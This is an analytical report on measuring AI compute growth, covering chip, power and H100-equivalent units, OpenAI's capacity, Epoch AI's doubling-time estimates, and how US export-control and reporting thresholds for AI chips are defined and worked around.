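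The choice of unit made little difference to the measured growth rate in the year to the third quarter of 2024. Buyers were mostly getting more H100s, so chip count, cost, power and compute all grew by a factor of about 2.5. Compute per watt fell by 4% because Nvidia sold 274,000 H20s that quarter, and H20s do little computation for the power they draw. Without the H20s, compute per watt would have risen by 6%.

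The following year, Blackwell chips replaced most of the H100s, and the growth rates varied more between units, from a factor of 1.1 for the number of chips to 6.7 for 4-bit compute. The 8-bit compute grew threefold because power grew by a factor of 1.9 and compute per watt by a factor of 1.7.

Average growth rates hide these jumps. Compute per chip rose by 5% in the first year and 180% in the second, an average of 1.7-fold a year. The number of chips also grew by an average of 1.7-fold a year. Both figures are close to the 1.6-fold a year that Pilz and colleagues found for supercomputers.

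Compute growth can also be estimated by multiplying growth in spending by growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI's price-performance data show that a dollar spent on chips bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation, an increase of about 1.4-fold a year. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, which implies compute growth of about 2.4-fold a year (1.7 × 1.4). This is only a rough check, since capital spending also pays for buildings, and measuring in bit-operations raises the figure for GB300s because of their 4-bit speed.

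### OpenAI's power and its computing power

OpenAI disclosed its total power capacity for three year-ends, and Epoch AI converted each figure into H100-equivalents:

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year (3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025). Over the two years, power capacity grew 9.5-fold and compute 17-fold. Compute per megawatt rose 1.8-fold because OpenAI added H100s and then Blackwells to a fleet that had included many A100s.

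The growth in compute per megawatt is an assumption, though, not a figure OpenAI reported. Epoch AI inferred which chips OpenAI was using from what Nvidia was selling at the time. If OpenAI took longer to install new chips than Epoch AI assumes, fewer of the chips it was running at the end of 2025 were Blackwells, and OpenAI's computing power grew more slowly.

Rounding also makes the early growth rates uncertain. OpenAI's reported power capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts in 2024, but the first figure could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 and the second anything from 0.55 to 0.65, so capacity could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3. Rounding matters much less for 2025.

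OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing grew 2.4-fold in 2025, more slowly than its power capacity. In Epoch AI's spending model, OpenAI's H100-equivalents grew 3.2-fold that year, compared with 4.5-fold in the power model, mostly because the spending model starts from a higher figure for 2024. Epoch AI trusts the power model more because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power capacity directly, whereas Epoch AI had to infer the year-end spending rate from annual totals.

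Comparing one company's growth with the world's requires using the same unit for both. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. In that unit, OpenAI grew about 50% faster than the world. Its power only tripled, so comparing its growth in power with the world's growth in H100-equivalents would wrongly suggest that OpenAI and the world grew at the same rate.

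Measuring some companies' growth in one unit and the world's in another would greatly distort a forecast. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the forecaster used the growth in power for the two companies and the growth in H100-equivalents for the world, the companies' forecast share would stay at 20%.

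### Inference capacity and 8-bit compute

Li measured all the AI chips sold to date both by 8-bit throughput and by the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In the year to mid-2026, 8-bit throughput grew 2.6-fold and capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, equivalent to doubling every 8.7 and 5.5 months respectively.

The average inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute rose by 77% (4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.77). Newer chips account for most of the increase, because on the index each H100-equivalent of GB300 racks has about ten times the inference capacity of an actual H100. Better software did not contribute, because the calculation gives each type of chip a fixed score.

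Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. A simplified fleet of only H100s and GB300 racks shows why a change of chip generation can't keep the two growth rates apart for long. Suppose the fleet's 8-bit compute grows 2.6-fold every year, and the GB300s' share of it rises from one-third to two-thirds and then to 100%:

| GB300s' share of 8-bit compute | Inference capacity per H100e (H100 = 1) | Growth in 8-bit compute | Growth in inference capacity |
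|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.0 | | |
| 2/3 | 6.9 | 2.6× | 4.5× |
| 100% | 9.9 | 2.6× | 3.7× |
| 100% | 9.9 | 2.6× | 2.6× |

Inference capacity grows faster only while the mix of chips is changing. Once every chip is a GB300, the two measures grow at the same rate.

In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a related reason to expect slower growth. It estimated that the world's AI compute was growing 3.4-fold a year and its total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Because memory was the main bottleneck at the time, inference capacity could briefly grow as fast as bandwidth, but in the long run the slower growth of compute would limit it. When Epoch AI modeled running a fixed AI system on the world's chips, inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year for both short and long inputs.

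Bandwidth sometimes grows more slowly than compute. Counting H200s as H100s, the combined 8-bit throughput of the chips Nvidia sold grew 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while their combined bandwidth only about doubled. The GB300's high index score is therefore due in large part to its larger memory and the fast links across its rack.

The next generation could reverse the gap. According to Nvidia's preliminary specifications, a Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit throughput of a GB300 but only 2.4 times the bandwidth and the same memory capacity. Unless faster links or other improvements compensate, an H100-equivalent of Rubins would have less inference capacity than an H100-equivalent of GB300s.

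### Growth of the stock and growth of sales

Two analysts who both use H100-equivalents can still report different growth rates if one measures the total stock of chips and the other measures the chips added each quarter or year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while the amount of new compute was 2.7 times as large as in 2024. These figures are enough to reconstruct the earlier years:

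- Stock at the end of 2024: 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 million
- Added in 2025: 20 − 6.7 = 13.3 million
- Added in 2024: 13.3 ÷ 2.7 = 4.9 million
- Stock at the end of 2023: 6.7 − 4.9 = 1.7 million, allowing for rounding

The last figure is close to the 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's sales data through 2023. The table continues the series on the assumption that additions grow 2.5-fold a year.

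| Year | Added (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 2.7× | 3.0× |
| 2026 (assumed) | 33 | 53 | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 2027 (assumed) | 83 | 137 | 2.5× | 2.6× |

The stock of AI compute grows faster than additions at first because it was so small before the boom. If additions keep growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth rate gradually falls to match. Growth in the world's AI compute could therefore slow even while chip sales keep growing as fast as before.

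A slowdown in sales would also show up much more clearly in additions than in the stock. If chip makers sold only as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, additions would not grow, but the stock would still grow by two-thirds.

### Seven months and nine months

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that global AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, a doubling time of 7 months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 6 to 8 months for the doubling time, or growth of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year. In October, Epoch AI reported growth of 2.5-fold a year, a doubling time of 9 months.

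The January and October figures both measure additions to the stock of compute. Epoch AI called the January figure the growth of "total available computing capacity", which suggests the stock itself, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the January trend line was fitted to the compute sold each quarter.

The January and October figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The January figure covers sales since 2022, while the October figure covers sales since 2024 and so leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5, or 3.3-fold a year, which matches the January figure. The two results are therefore consistent, and the change in doubling time from 7 to 9 months isn't evidence that growth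 slowed during 2026.

The January figure may also be slightly too high, because Epoch AI has only partial data for 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, and missing early sales make later growth look faster. The October figure is the better estimate of current growth.

Other published figures happen to have the same doubling times but measure different things. Pilz and colleagues found a 9-month doubling time for the performance of leading supercomputers. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. That rate depends on how much hardware companies put at one site, not on how much they buy in total.

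That record would have grown more slowly in megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1.475 million at the end of November 2026, a doubling every 7 months. If Colossus 1 had only H100s at first, it needed about 145 megawatts of IT power, compared with 1,246 for Colossus 2, so power doubled about every 9 months.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly additions has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Compute per chip rises quickly when a new generation arrives and then levels off, and the sales data did not yet include Rubin.

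If Nvidia's customers switched from GB300 racks to the same number of Rubin chips, quarterly sales measured in chips would stay the same. Sales would grow 1.6-fold measured in IT power, 2.3-fold in 4-bit compute and 3.5-fold in 8-bit compute. In the switch to Blackwell, 4-bit compute grew about twice as fast as 8-bit compute, so the format that showed the fastest growth in 2025 would show less growth than 8-bit in the switch to Rubin.

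## Units written into export rules and reporting thresholds

Exporters need to know whether a chip is restricted before they ship it, so regulators mostly use peak ratings, which exporters can calculate from a datasheet, rather than achieved speeds or inference tests. Chip makers can also design around a published limit. Nvidia has built several chips to fit US limits on exports to China, and those chips are strong on measures the limits didn't cover.

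### Chip-to-chip links, 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, sets the export rules for AI chips. Its October 2022 rule required a license to send a chip to China if the chip's peak speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Peak speed multiplied by bit length is now called total processing performance (TPP).

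In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the rule as a ban on chips equal to or better than the A100. The A100 only just met the rule's thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links alone. Its A800 had the A100's full arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which counts as one H100-equivalent, had the same link speed and a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit.

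Slower links make large training runs harder, but developers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Performance density, 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the 2022 test, partly to simplify the calculations. As CSET notes, the bureau dropped the link-speed condition that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. It kept the 4,800 limit and added performance density, which *The Fab visualizations* defines as TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters.

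The rule also requires exporters to calculate TPP from dense ratings. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, they have to use the highest value.

For data center chips, the thresholds form two levels. Export Compliance Daily gives the figures for the lower one.

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
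| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send lower-level chips to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days. Upper-level data center chips needed a license, which the bureau would normally refuse.

The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. An A100 has 826 square millimeters of silicon and a density of 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, and would still be in the upper level. Four equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule.

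The H20 falls just below the new thresholds. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1% below 2,400. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100, but with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Its density is therefore 2.9, below the 3.2 that would put a chip with its TPP in the lower level.

A chip with the H20's TPP but the H100's density of 19.4 would need only about 122 square millimeters of silicon. It would be in the upper level, although it could do no more arithmetic than the H20. The density test therefore gives makers a reason to waste silicon. It also requires the chip's silicon area, which datasheets often omit.

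Because there are several thresholds, how far a chip exceeds "the limit" depends on which one is used. IFP puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the TPP threshold, which matches the lowest figure in the rule, 1,600. Their TPP is 6.6 times the 2,400 threshold that limited the H20 and 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centers, such as a gaming chip, is outside these controls if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707.

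### Memory bandwidth, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory, so the H20 could have more memory bandwidth than the H100 and be good at inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Press reports put the memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, reportedly had 1,398 gigabytes per second.

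The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the published rules as a condition for more lenient license review. Since January 15, 2026, the bureau has reviewed license applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Before then, it presumed it would deny them.

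| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |

The chip figures come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, which uses a rounded speed for the MI325X. AMD's rating gives a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit. In this case the government seems to have fitted the limits to existing chips, since the rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

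The number format determines whether a third chip, Nvidia's proposed B30A for China, would qualify. The B30A is roughly half of a B300. At the speed of the B300's rack version, it would have a TPP of about 20,000 at 8 bits, which is under the limit, and 30,000 at 4 bits, which is over it. Exporters have to use the highest TPP, so the B30A is too fast to qualify, even though its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second is well under the bandwidth limit.

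The memory definition counts memory chips both inside and outside the processor's package, so a maker can't lower the figure by moving them. The bureau no longer relies on datasheets alone and now requires an independent US laboratory to check samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. This rule sets no limit on link speed or memory capacity, but the exporter must report both.

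#### Whether the H200 rule caps total compute

For each product, the January rule caps the aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau at 50% of the TPP that the maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the license application.

For a single product, this amounts to a cap on the number of chips, because every H200 has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, it could apply to send up to 300,000 to China, which equals 300,000 H100-equivalents. AMD would have a separate allowance for the MI325X, so the rule sets no overall limit for China.

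The cap is still tight enough to rule out some forecasts. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia exports three million H200s to China in 2026, which the cap would allow only if six million had gone to US customers. But Nvidia's chief executive put sales of all Hopper chips outside China at four million through October 2025. Even if every one had been an H200 for use in the United States, the cap would have been two million. Two million H200s would still exceed the 1.36 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts from China's legal imports and domestic chips through 2025.

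### Thresholds for clusters and countries

A rule on individual chips doesn't limit how many a buyer can combine, so the US government has also tried thresholds for total computing capacity. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for AI training. The requirement applied only to clusters whose machines were in one data center and connected by a network running at over 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

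The order did not specify a number format, which made a large difference:

- At 8 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ 1,979 trillion = 50,500 H100s
- At 16 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ 989.5 trillion = 101,100 H100s

The peak performance of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Colossus in September 2024, was therefore almost twice the threshold at 8-bit precision and about 1% below it at 16-bit. Using sparse ratings would have doubled both figures. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, but never finalized, excluded sparse ratings but still did not specify the number of bits.

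The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, used TPP to limit how much computing power each country could import. Most countries outside a small group of close US allies would have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100-equivalents at 15,832 TPP per H100.

The allowance would have covered fewer H100-equivalents for a country that bought GB300s. Each has a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits, so 790 million would cover about 13,200 of them, equal to only 33,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit throughput. The chip's 4-bit speed would have counted against the allowance whether or not the country's developers used it. This would not have happened with B200s or Rubins, because their TPP is no higher at 4 bits than at 8.

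The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and rescinded it in November 2026. Neither the 10²⁰ threshold nor the country allowances were in force at the end of 2026.

### The remote-access threshold of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could avoid the chip rules by renting computing capacity. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

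The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center that they know will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores and social media companies use.

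Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP. The table converts that threshold into a number of chips, using each chip's highest TPP and the power figures from earlier in this report.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | H100e, 8-bit | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 | 760 | 2.2 |
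| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 758 | 1.1 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 505 | 0.44 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 758 | 0.31 |

The threshold is low compared with current data centers. It is equivalent to 95 eight-chip H100 servers, and two of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks exceed it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about one million H100-equivalents of compute abroad, over 1,300 times the threshold.

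The threshold's weak point is probably how it defines the boundary of a data center. It applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer that rented 700 H100s at each of 100 unlinked sites would have 70,000 in total, yet each site would be below the threshold. Those chips would be poorly suited to a single large training run but could work well for running models for users.

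The 2023 thresholds still help determine which chips count as advanced, and the January 2026 policy still governs how the bureau reviews the H200. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports guidance from May 2026 that the license requirement covers companies headquartered in China wherever they receive the chips.

### Sites defined in megawatts

US federal and state governments have also used megawatts to define large sites, mainly in rules about permits and electricity. A July 2025 executive order on data center permitting defined a data center project as a facility needing more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference and similar work. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, set special grid-connection rules for users of 75 megawatts or more. That threshold covers any large electricity user, including cryptocurrency mines, so it doesn't identify AI sites on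 its own.

The 100-megawatt and 10²⁰ thresholds happened to cover sites of similar size when the H100 was the standard chip. The table shows how they diverge. Its figures are for 8-bit operations and rest on the assumptions that the 100 megawatts are facility power and that peak PUE is 1.2.

| Chip | IT power needed to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s (megawatts) | H100e at a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 149 | 28,000 |
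| H100 | 73 | 57,000 |
| GB300 | 44 | 95,000 |
| Rubin | 21 | 205,000 |

A fixed FLOP/s threshold covers physically smaller sites with each chip generation, while a fixed megawatt threshold covers buildings of about the same size, but the computing power that fits below it grows. Just under 100 megawatts of Rubins would provide four times the compute of the cluster that the 2023 order targeted but fall outside the permitting definition.

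Thresholds in operations per second and in megawatts also treat slow chips differently. If each of the three example fleets were at one site, fleets A and B would far exceed the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits. Fleet C's 300,000 H20s would fall below it at 0.89 × 10²⁰, although they need about 333 megawatts of IT power and have the most memory bandwidth of the three. A megawatt threshold would cover all three fleets and wouldn't require a choice of number format.

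A megawatt threshold therefore helps a rule find large AI sites even when their chips are designed to look weak on paper. However, power capacity is a weaker measure of what a site can do, and an operator could stay under the threshold by splitting its load among several grid connections or generating power on site. A threshold can also give developers a reason to exceed it. The permitting order offered faster approvals, so a developer planning 95 megawatts had a reason to ask for 101.

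### Fixed and moving thresholds

The 4,800 limit has stayed the same since October 2022 while chips have become much faster. It equals 30% of the H100's TPP, 8% of the GB300's and about 3% of Rubin's. The newer limit of 21,000, which the bureau published in January 2026, is becoming outdated just as quickly, since it equals 35% of the GB300's TPP but only 15% of Rubin's. A single future rack with 20% more TPP than a Vera Rubin rack would exceed the remote-access threshold.

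Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the rule. In 2023 the bureau wanted to control chips that were still useful for training AI with military applications. The existence of a faster chip doesn't make an older one less useful for that, which favors a fixed number. The January 2026 rule is partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Because that goal is relative, a fixed number serves it less well as both countries' chips improve.

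A fixed limit can also come to restrict chips no faster than those the other country already makes. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,800, more than twice the 4,800 limit. Supporters of raising the limit can argue that withholding an equally fast American chip achieves little. McGuire answers that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese-made ones.

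The bureau can revise a threshold, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) cited press reports that the bureau would update the rules at least once a year. The diffusion rule had an adjustable compute threshold for AI models, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The 50% cap on H200 exports rises automatically as US customers receive more H200s.

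A limit that adjusts automatically can allow more exports than the government intends. If the January rule had set its limit at 35% of the best American chip's TPP, Rubin would have raised the limit from 21,000 to 49,000. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, would then have met the TPP condition without anyone deciding that China should have it.

Moving thresholds are also harder to comply with. A company can check its own datasheet against a fixed TPP limit, but a relative limit depends on other companies' products or on sales up to a given date. Chip makers start designing years before they ship, so a sudden change can leave them with chips they can't sell. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments after the April 2025 license requirement.

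More notice would reduce such losses, but it would also give buyers time to stockpile. Companies asked the bureau for longer delays after the 2022 rule, and it replied that six months would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment before the controls took effect. This objection applies only when the government tightens a rule, because buyers gain nothing by stockpiling before it loosens one.

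A fixed number with scheduled reviews therefore seems better than an automatic formula. The government could announce increases well in advance and still tighten the rule quickly when a new chip exposes a gap. Reviews would also have to cover which attributes to limit, since changing the TPP limit alone would not have addressed the H20's fast memory.
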